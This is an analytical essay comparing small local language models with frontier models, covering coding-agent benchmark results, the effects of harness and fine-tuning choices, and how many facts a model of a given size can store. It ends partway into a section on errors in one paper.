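itayinbarr (2026), in *little-coder*, reports the result of running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. The model attempted each of the 89 tasks five times and solved 24.6%, with a margin of 3.2 points, for rank 120 on the official leaderboard. An earlier version of little-coder with the same model had solved 78.67% of the much shorter Aider exercises. The two tests differ in more than length, but the drop is in the direction that compounding errors would predict.

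The table compares this result with others on the same 89 tasks. Terminus 2 is the Terminal-Bench team's own harness.

| Model | Harness | Who reported it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | little-coder | itayinbarr | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | little-coder | itayinbarr | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | not stated | Alibaba | 51.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Terminus 2 | Vals AI | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Terminus 2 | Vals AI | 44.9% |
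| Qwen3.6-27B | Terminus 2 | Alibaba | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2 | Vals AI | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | official leaderboard | 82.0% |

The fairest comparison is Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), in which one company ran every model in the same harness. The best local model scored 28 points below the best frontier model. The 82.0% comes from Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*, a copy of the official results from spring 2026, and is 57 points above the little-coder score.

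Much of that 57-point difference comes from the conditions of the run. Alibaba's score for the same 35B model, given in The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks*, is twice itayinbarr's. The tasks have time limits that leaderboard entrants can't change, and a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory has to keep most of this model in slower ordinary memory. little-coder also stopped each attempt after 40 turns. For its 27B model, Alibaba Cloud allowed three hours per task on a machine with 32 processor cores and 48 GB of memory. The extra time and hardware may account for much of its 14-point lead over Vals AI's result with the same model and harness. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the benchmark's next version repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, including some where a valid solution couldn't finish within the allowed resources.

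On the repaired version, the newer Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.4% of tasks in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 87.6%. Qwen measured 73.0% for the same Qwen model and Artificial Analysis measured 79.8%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In Vals AI's runs, the local model used 1.12 million tokens per task, about four times Opus's 0.27 million, and still solved fewer tasks.

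A well-fitted harness can raise a small cloud model's score on these tasks. Barakhov's *How Far Can a Small Coding Model Go With a Better Harness?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini scored 61.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, over 445 runs that cost $27 in computing. OpenAI hasn't published that model's size, so the result is weak evidence of what a model that fits on a laptop can do.

### The lag in task length

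METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. From METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed models, and that closed models' horizons are 1.74 times as long at any given point. The ratio follows from the lag because closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, and 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) is 1.74. Open-weight models' horizons double every 3.9 months, so the lag should be shrinking.

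Mozilla calls its method a simplified reproduction, and the estimate is for the best open-weight models, which are far too large for a personal computer. If local models lag closed ones by 6 to 12 months in task length, as they do on general tests, closed models would handle tasks about 2 to 4.5 times as long. This extrapolation may understate the gap, given local models' results on the hardest terminal tasks.

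If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, an open-weight model with a horizon 1.74 times shorter than a closed model's succeeds about 30% of the time (0.5^1.74) on a task that the closed model completes half the time. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so Mozilla oversimplifies when it writes that either kind of model can do a task of under eight hours and neither can do one of more than twelve. Twelve hours is the length at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time, so it should fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones.

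### Do good tests and smaller subtasks solve the problem?

People who use small models for long work often reply that nobody should hand over 50 steps at once. A person or a stronger model can divide the work into parts, each with its own test to catch mistakes before the next part begins. The arithmetic supports them, as the table shows for a 50-step task, assuming a model that gets 95% of its steps right, with a perfect check and one retry for each part.

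| Where the check comes | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 15% |
| After every 10 steps | 42% |
| After every 5 steps | 59% |
| After every step | 88% |

The model would need 27 full attempts, or 1,350 steps, to reach an 88% success rate with a check only at the end. With a check after every step, it needs about 53 steps.

The evidence from real runs is less encouraging, because failing models tend to keep going. In Dan and colleagues' study, the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run with the same model and harness. The 9B model in little-coder spent 2.8 times as long on an average failed exercise as on a solved one, so more than half of its time went on failures. According to itayinbarr, some failed runs tried one idea after another until the 20 turns ran out, and in Rust, compiler errors could use up the turns before the program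 ever ran. Without a limit, such a run might never end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes agent loops that keep triggering model and tool calls because they have no effective limit. Failed runs are probably longer partly because their tasks are harder, so stopping them early would save time but wouldn't turn many of them into successes.

Small subtasks help only if someone can define them. The test is often obvious for a bug with a known symptom, but much of the work of writing a new program is deciding what its parts are and how to test them. A small model that plans badly can pass its own tests and still build the wrong thing. If a person does this planning, the model finishes more of the task, but the person has done some of the hardest work.

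Failed runs also add to the tokens used per solved task. Suppose a failed run uses twice as many tokens as a successful one. A model that solves a quarter of its tasks has three failed runs for every successful one, so it uses seven times as many tokens per solved task as a single successful run would. For a model that solves 88%, the figure is about 1.3 times. On a home computer the tokens are nearly free, but the owner still has to wait for the failed runs and identify them.

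## What is gained by training the model and the harness for each other?

Most of the harnesses discussed so far are general products, and the models ran in them as released. Developers can match the two more closely by training a model on records of work in one harness or by rewriting the harness for one model. Training has raised local models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 8 to 25 points, but much of that gain disappears when the model runs in another harness. Automatic changes to the harness have added only a few points on coding tests, though far more on some specialised tasks. Developers of frontier models can use nearly all of the same methods.

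### Training a model on one harness's records

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. For a coding agent, the examples are recorded runs, each with the task, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the harness's responses. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a full procedure that they ran mostly in mini-SWE-agent.

1. Collect tasks that have tests. The team used real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that pass only after a correct fix.
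2. Record stronger models at work. Two large open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, tried each task five times.
3. Filter the records. The team dropped runs longer than 64,000 tokens and runs with malformed commands or tools that the harness doesn't have. About 107,000 runs remained.
4. Fine-tune the small model to predict the stronger model's reasoning and actions, but not the harness's replies. About 30% of the runs had failed. From those, the team used only the stretches in which the stronger model, looking back, judged that success was becoming more likely.
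5. Apply reinforcement learning. The small model tries about 2,000 tasks that it solves occasionally but no more than half the time, and hidden tests decide the reward.

In the last step, the training compares attempts at the same task:

credit for an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If four of eight attempts pass, each pass scores +1 and each failure −1. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Peng and colleagues therefore ran 16 attempts per task and tried to pick eight that included three to five passes.

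In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 64.3% of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning and 67.5% after reinforcement learning. The newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 61.4% before training. It reached 69.7% after reinforcement learning with a reward that also graded how carefully the model tested its own changes. It reached 73.0% when a 4B model, trained on records from old experiments, picked the best of several attempts.

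In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 92% of nearly the same tasks in the same harness. The 8.3-point gain from reinforcement learning closes about 27% of the gap to that score, though the runs come from different teams. The next Qwen release, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did almost as well without this training, solving about 67% in Liu and Han's runs. On SWE-rebench V2, a harder set of bug reports, Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned model solved 22.4% before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.1% and GPT-5.2 solved 20.6%, but on only 60 tasks.

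### What happens in another harness

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran four tuned models of 30B to 32B parameters in harnesses other than the one that suited them. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks they solved. OpenHands is an open-source coding harness that supplies most of the public training records.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
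|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untuned | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, which couldn't read its tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to planning habits that differ between harnesses, such as when to stop exploring and how to divide the work.

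Most of what the tuned models lost in other harnesses was their gain from training. They still beat their untuned originals in every case except SWE-Lego in OpenCode. The Nebius model's lead over its original shrank from 24.5 points in OpenHands to 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between harnesses, but untuned Qwen3-32B also fell from 29.0 to 8.0, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause. The tuned models' OpenHands scores also come from their makers, which may exaggerate the drops.

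Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on only 576 successful runs, each with a written plan, recorded in Claude Code with a larger model, GLM-4.7. The fine-tuned model's score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code and reached 54.6% in a newer version of it. The model gained only 1.6 points in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent, harnesses it hadn't trained in. The researchers regard these smaller gains as evidence that the skill transfers, but identical runs on this benchmark can differ by more than that, so the gains could be chance.

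The obvious remedy is to train in several harnesses at once. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on personal-assistant tasks. Training in the ZeroClaw harness alone added 13.5 points in ZeroClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together added 20.3 points in Codex, but Codex was then one of the training harnesses. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) used a stricter test, training in four harnesses and testing in a fifth. According to *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), mixing the harnesses did not improve results in the fifth, and changing the test harness affected scores more than changing the training method.

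The loss doesn't matter to someone who always uses the same harness, but it does to anyone who picks a tuned model by its published score and then runs it in a different one.

### Changing the harness around a frozen model

The other approach leaves the model's parameters alone and improves the harness. Meta-Harness, by Yoonho Lee and colleagues, searches over the harness's code. A coding agent reads the code, scores and run records of earlier versions, then writes a new version. The search runs the new version on a set of tasks, saves the results and repeats.

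Zheng and colleagues started such a search from GenericAgent, the weakest harness in their comparison. The search raised the scores of Qwen 3.6-flash from 38.5% to 45.1%, GLM 5.1 from 62.9% to 65.7%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 71.5% to 74.9%. The weakest model gained the most, but it still scored almost 18 points lower than it did in Hermes Agent, which people built by hand.

HarnessBridge, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBridge*, puts a second, much smaller model between the main model and its environment. This controller has 0.8B parameters and does two jobs:

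- Before the main model's turn, it decides whether to keep, shorten or drop each earlier step, and puts a short list of open errors and goals at the top. The harness keeps the full history, so nothing is lost for good.
- After the main model proposes an action, it lets the action through or rejects it. A rejection must state the problem, point to evidence in the history and suggest an alternative. Without evidence, the action goes through.

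The team trained the controller on successful SWE-bench runs that a larger model had annotated. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with Terminus 2 as the baseline. The team tested the larger models only on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Test | Terminus 2 | Meta-Harness | HarnessBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 30.3 | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified | 61.6 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
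| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 57.3 | not run | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 53.9 | not run | 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64.0 | not run | 65.2 |

With HarnessBridge, the local model solved three more of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and Opus solved one more. The local model's gain closes about 10% of its gap to Opus and is small enough to be due to chance. The paper's text gives the gain as 11.2 points, which doesn't match its table. On SWE-bench Verified, both automatic methods did slightly worse than the hand-written Terminus 2.

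The clearer benefit is that the local model read 47% fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench and 23% fewer on SWE-bench Verified, which would save time on a home computer. These figures exclude the tokens that the controller reads. The controller also has to be well trained and cautious about rejecting actions. The local model solved 24.7% of Terminal-Bench with an untrained 0.8B model as the controller, and 25.8% with a controller that rejected actions too readily.

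Larger gains appear on specialised work. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) builds a harness for security agents from a few hundred training runs with a particular model. On SEC-bench, Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points from its own harness and 24.5 from one built for another local model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. The Muse-Glimmer harness lowered the score of OpenAI's 120B open-weight model by 12.2 points. A harness fitted to one model can therefore be worse than an ordinary one for another, just as a tuned model can do worse in a new harness. Choosing among existing harnesses helps less. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), picking a harness for each model instead of using one for all of them raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

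### Moving a harness's habits into the model

Ye and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first have a coding agent build a specialised harness for Qwen3.5-9B in each of three areas: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps, and working out which chemicals could produce a given molecule. The 9B model then works in a plain harness with a single command-line tool. GPT-5.6 Sol reviews each step the model proposes, using guidance from the specialised harness, and either accepts it or replaces it with one the plain harness can run. For each area, they fine-tune a separate copy of the 9B model on that area's 282 to 500 runs. Each copy learns the behaviour in those runs and no longer needs the specialised harness. All the scores below come from tasks outside the training set.

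| Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Specialised harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Fine-tuned, plain harness | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |

Fine-tuning beat the specialised harness on spreadsheets and apps, where the harness mostly enforced routines such as inspecting a file before changing it. It did worse on chemistry, where the harness also supplied knowledge of reactions and a program for checking molecules. This suggests that a small model learns procedures more easily than facts. A single copy trained on all 1,269 runs averaged 35.8%, lower than the separate copies but well above the untuned model.

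The guidance given to the reviewer mattered more than the reviewer's strength. The 9B model stayed at 12% when it trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's own chemistry runs, and reached only 15% when the reviewer had the correct answers but no guidance. Ye and colleagues suggest that a strong model rarely makes the small model's mistakes, so its runs don't show how to recover from them.

Self-review, an option for someone with only a local model, didn't work for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of the four models that Ye and colleagues tested this way on chemistry. It solved 16% of tasks in the plain harness and 12% when it also reviewed its own steps, a difference of four tasks in 100. Self-review with the specialised guidance reached 36%, but running the model in the specialised harness reached 48%. When reviewing itself, the model replaced 66% of its steps, and the replacements did more harm than good. GPT-5.6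 Sol scored about the same either way, with 67% when it reviewed itself with the guidance and 66% in the specialised harness.

### How tuning on the test tasks inflates a gain

Zheng and colleagues warn that their Meta-Harness gains don't give a fair comparison, because the search used feedback from the same 350 tasks that produced the final scores. The search might add a rule that helps with only one of those tasks, which would raise the score without making the harness better in general. Ye and colleagues guard against this by forbidding the coding agent to write answers, file names or cell addresses from individual tasks into the harness.

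Choosing the version with the highest score partly selects for luck. If identical runs give different results on 13% of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, as they did on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 4 percentage points above their average.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured how much of a gain comes from repeated attempts. They ran three cloud models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the tests as feedback, and averaged the scores:

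| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting harness | 67.6% |
| One attempt after searching for a better harness | 69.7% |
| Any success among five attempts during the search | 79.0% |
| Any success among five attempts in the starting harness | 82.0% |

The harness search gains more than 11 points when every task solved during the search counts, but only about 2 when the model gets one attempt. Giving the model five tries in the unchanged harness did better than the search. Without test results as feedback, the search lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. The improved harnesses carried over only weakly to new tasks. The search did help on long computer games, where feedback is frequent and the rules are unfamiliar.

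A harness tuned on one kind of task can also hurt performance on another. Kim and colleagues took a harness that a coding agent had improved for gpt-oss-20b and used it on three text-classification tests from other areas. With a single attempt, it scored slightly higher than the original harness on two of the tests, but with 64 attempts it scored 6 to 11 points lower on all three.

### Can frontier laboratories use the same methods?

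Harness search doesn't require a small model, and several studies show gains for frontier models. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex raised that model's Terminal-Bench score from 72.2% to 80.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 53.0% to 58.3%. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on tasks outside the search. These gains of 3.4 to 8.4 points are at least as large as the 3.4 points the local model gained with HarnessBridge, so there is little sign that automatic harness changes narrow the gap between local and frontier models on coding.

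Weaker models sometimes gain much more, though. A harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash in *Harness^2* (2026) added 17.3 points to the large open-weight model GLM-5 on coding tasks but only 2.6 to Claude Opus 4.8. Across Ye and colleagues' three areas, the specialised harnesses raised the average of the local model Qwen3.5-9B by 18.4 points and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by about 5, which shrank the gap from 53 points to 40. The comparison favours Qwen, because the coding agent had built those harnesses around Qwen's failures and GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum on the apps test.

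Training gives small models an advantage that the best model lacks, because they can learn from the recorded runs of a much stronger model. This probably explains part of the 24-point gains of the older 30B models in Thangarajah and colleagues' table. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and tests, so frontier labs can use it too, with more computing power and records from their own harnesses. They can also build the results into their next models, which local models then have to catch up with.

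## How many facts can a model of a given size hold?

Better harnesses and extra training change how a small model works more than what it knows. In Ye and colleagues' chemistry tests, the fine-tuned model did worse than the harness that supplied the facts. The number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store. Published estimates imply that a 27B model could hold at most about 7 to 12 GB of arbitrary facts, and less once some of that capacity is used for language and reasoning. On a quiz about increasingly obscure facts, local models score roughly 20 to 25 points lower than an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and newer small models have barely improved on older ones of the same size.

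### Why an arbitrary fact takes up space

A model can multiply 17 by 24 with the rules it uses for any other multiplication, so it doesn't need to store the answer. But it has to store the year a particular museum opened, because no rule gives that year. In information theory, identifying one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the example of a founding year, which takes about 9 bits if it could equally be any of the roughly 500 years from 1500 to 2025. Better training can't reduce this, because fewer bits couldn't distinguish the right year from all the others.

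A minimum size follows:

minimum number of parameters = bits in the facts ÷ bits that each parameter can hold

Researchers measure the second number by training models on more and more made-up material until the models can't store any more. Researchers use made-up material because no model has seen it before and they know exactly how many bits it contains.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The first five facts were chosen at random and add up to about 47 bits per person. The city of work adds no bits because it follows from the employer. They turned these facts into short biographies with varied wording, trained models on them from scratch, and calculated how many bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy. After enough training,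 the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their size or shape. The models could also use the facts to answer questions about the people, so they had learned more than the wording.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They then measured how much the model helps to compress the strings:

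bits memorised = bits in the strings − bits still needed to write them out with the model's help

Writing out the strings takes no further bits if the model predicts every token with certainty, and as many bits as before if it has learned nothing. The researchers enlarged the data set until the number of memorised bits levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so a parameter's capacity depends little on its precision, at least in that range.

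*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this kind of test with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The table shows how much space for facts each estimate implies in a 27B model. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training text.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 12.2 GB |
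| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 6.8 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 3.4 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 2.7 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.4 GB |

A model with a trillion parameters would hold 250 to 450 GB by the two highest estimates. All the estimates together span a factor of five, partly because they count different things. Morris and colleagues credit a model for any token it predicts better than chance, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only what it needs to get facts right. All the estimates also extrapolate a long way, assuming that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size, as it did within each experiment. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' capacity measurements had 6.9 million parameters, about 1/4,000 as many as a 27B model.

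The last row of the table matters most to someone with a home computer. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding parameters to 8 bits did no harm but that rounding to 4 bits cut capacity by about two thirds. They used an older rounding method on models filled to the limit with facts, and a model with room to spare may lose less. Still, a 4-bit file could lose rare facts while its average score for predicting text hardly changes.

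### Why real models stay below the limit

The limit on how many facts a model can hold is quite high. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a 7B model at 2 bits per parameter. A 27B model has room for nearly four times as much. This limit therefore doesn't prove that a local model must lack anything a good encyclopedia contains.

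Real models fall short of the ceiling partly because some facts are repeated too rarely in training and partly because the data contains junk. A fact that appears 100 times takes up about twice as many parameters as one that appears 1,000 times. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts useless text, the model's capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold with 100 exposures per fact, but only 1.3-fold with 1,000. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold because the model learned on its own to prioritize that text. These results support Karpathy's hope that cleaner data would leave small models with more room.

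The parameters also have to hold grammar, reasoning and code, and they can keep only a tiny fraction of the training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per training token, so it has to discard nearly everything that isn't a reusable pattern.

### The Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Quizzes can measure how far real models fall below the ceiling. For three years, Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, asked each new model about an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. Li expanded this test into a benchmark of 1,400 questions, grouped into seven levels of obscurity.

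GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, most of them easy. The harder questions came mainly from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer science researchers. Li excluded questions whose answers a model could calculate. When asked about a researcher, the model has to name the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author, because it could guess the subfield alone.

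Li then sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models: four from Qwen with 0.5B, 7.6B, 32B and 235B parameters, the 1T Kimi K2.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that all six missed. The table gives an example from each tier and the share of questions that three models each answered correctly.

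| Tier | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | Kimi K2.6 (1T) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | The year Hunan Normal University opened | 84% | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | The year the journal *Cancer* first appeared | 49% | 94% | 96% |
| 5 | The year someone founded the town of Eliot, Maine | 17% | 83% | 95% |
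| 6 | The year the Museu da Misericórdia opened | 8% | 16% | 67% |
| 7 | The river that the Bolshaya Khopa, in northern Russia, flows into | 8% | 6% | 20% |
| Average | | 51.8% | 71.2% | 82.6% |

The local model is as good as the others on common knowledge. It starts to fall behind at tier 3, and by tier 5 it misses five questions in six, most of which GPT-5.5 gets right. Kimi K2.6's tier-5 score may be somewhat inflated, because its previous version helped to define that tier.

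Li plotted the average scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

accuracy in % = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, and each doubling adds about 4.8. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). It predicts 47% for a 27B model and 72% for a 1T model, a gap of 25 points. The measured gaps are similar. Gemma 4 31B scores 47.0%, 24 points below Kimi K2.6, and Qwen3.5-27B scores 19 points below Kimi. The best local-size model in Li's results, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scores 54.8%, 28 points below GPT-5.5.

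The score rises with the logarithm of size because models learn the most common facts first. A model with twice the parameters can store about twice as many facts, but the extra ones are rarer, so they add only a few points on a quiz that ranges from famous facts to obscure ones.

This straight line is partly a result of the test's design. A ladder of open-weight models, each 4 to 15 times larger than the one below it, determined which questions belong in which tier, so moving up one rung adds about one tier, or a seventh of the total score. The line held when Li refitted it with each model left out in turn, but the refits used the same tiers. SimpleQA is a better check because its questions weren't sorted this way. Among ten open-weight models with published SimpleQA scores, size explained 90% of the variation there too.

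### Total or active parameters?

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the quiz scores better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. Part of that gap exists because most of these models have 10B to 40B active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship look weak. Even so, total parameters are clearly the better predictor. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 3B active parameters, scored 54.8%, slightly above the dense 27B model in the same family, while Meta's dense Llama 3.2 3B scored 31.8%.

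Allen-Zhu and Li found the same with their invented biographies. A model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as many facts. Parameters that are idle for one token can hold facts used for another, so a mixture-of-experts design reduces a local model's knowledge only slightly.

### No clear gain at a fixed size

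According to the Densing Law, the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given score on general tests halves about every 3.5 months. If the same applied to obscure facts, a model of fixed size would gain about 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or about 15 points a year. Li tested this by adding release dates to the analysis of 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, or about 1.6 a year. The 95% interval runs from a small loss to a gain of about 4 points a year, so the data are consistent with no improvement but rule out a gain near 15 points.

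Li ran the same analysis on the scores that companies publish for other tests:

| Test | Open-weight models | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

Models of the same size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning, and size matters less on those tests. On GPQA Diamond, a model would score about 24 points higher than one of the same size released a year earlier.

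The flat trend means that the training methods that made small models better at reasoning have not made them know noticeably more. This finding is more useful for judging small models than Li's broader claim that the trend refutes the Densing Law. That claim goes too far, because nobody proposed the law for rare facts.

Models also vary around this average. Google's Gemma models of 27B to 31B scored 42.8%, 46.5% and 47.0% over three generations. Qwen did better, going from 46.6% with Qwen3-32B to 51.8% with the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, which is what the line predicts for a 55B model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284B parameters, scored 74.8%, which the line predicts for 1.5T. Better training can therefore fit more facts into a model of the same size, as the experiments with junk text suggest. But if the best training makes a small model score like an average model about twice its size, it recovers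 about 5 of the 25 points.

### Evidence from other tests

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock et al., 2026) measured recall by asking 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, rather than by writing quiz questions. The topics ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system checked each reference's title, author list, year, journal and identifier against public databases.

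Parameter count and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality across 16 dense models with between 1B and 405B parameters. Within a single family, they explained 74 to 94%, though each family had only three to six models. In three of the four families, a tenfold increase in size raised the quality score by 22 to 24 points out of 100. A tenfold increase in publications on the topic raised it by about 8 points.

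Smith and colleagues explain this in terms of signal and noise. A model stores more concepts than it has separate directions for, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other. Frequent repetition strengthens a concept's signal, and more parameters reduce the interference, or noise. The model recalls a fact when the signal is stronger than the noise. Their data fit this account but don't prove it, and differences in training data could account for much of the remaining 40% of variation.

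Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, tests knowledge of facts from business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The benchmark also measures a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a model with under 2 billion parameters, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Fable's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

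So a very small model can admit ignorance more reliably than the best frontier model, although a low rate of wrong guesses doesn't measure how many answers it knows. Li's results also indicate that guessing has little to do with size. On the three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 guessed wrongly on 98 to 99% of the questions it failed, while OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 models did so on only 3 to 4%. Google's smaller Gemma models did so on 89 to 97%. Training determines whether a model guesses or declines. This helps local models, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can at least look for the missing fact.

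### Does reasoning help a model remember?

Reasoning before answering might help a model retrieve stored facts that it can't produce immediately, for example by recalling related ones first. Li compared 30 pairs of models with reasoning switched on and off. Accuracy rose in 18 pairs, and the average gain was 2.3 points, as much as the line predicts for 40% more parameters. The benefit was largest for moderately hard questions and disappeared in tier 7. This pattern fits Li's view that reasoning helps a model find facts it has stored but can't create ones it hasn't.

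Some of the gain may be unrelated to memory. The changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3, and in the most extreme cases, what had mainly changed was the models' willingness to answer. The table shows the results on the tier-5 questions.

| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Declined without reasoning | Declined with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 84% | about 64% | about 4% |
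| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25% | 71% | about 74% | about 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 48% | about 15% | about 50% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have declined to answer because it couldn't find the answer without reasoning, or because its training had made it cautious when it isn't reasoning. The scores don't show which. Reasoning does little to close the gap between local and large models, because both can use it. Kimi K2.6 scored 19 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B with both models reasoning.

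### The errors in the first version

Li's paper became widely known for estimating the sizes of closed models rather than for its findings about small ones. It used the line in reverse, to go from a model's score to its size, and the first version put GPT-5.5 at an estimated 9.7T parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) then reproduced the work in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious faults.

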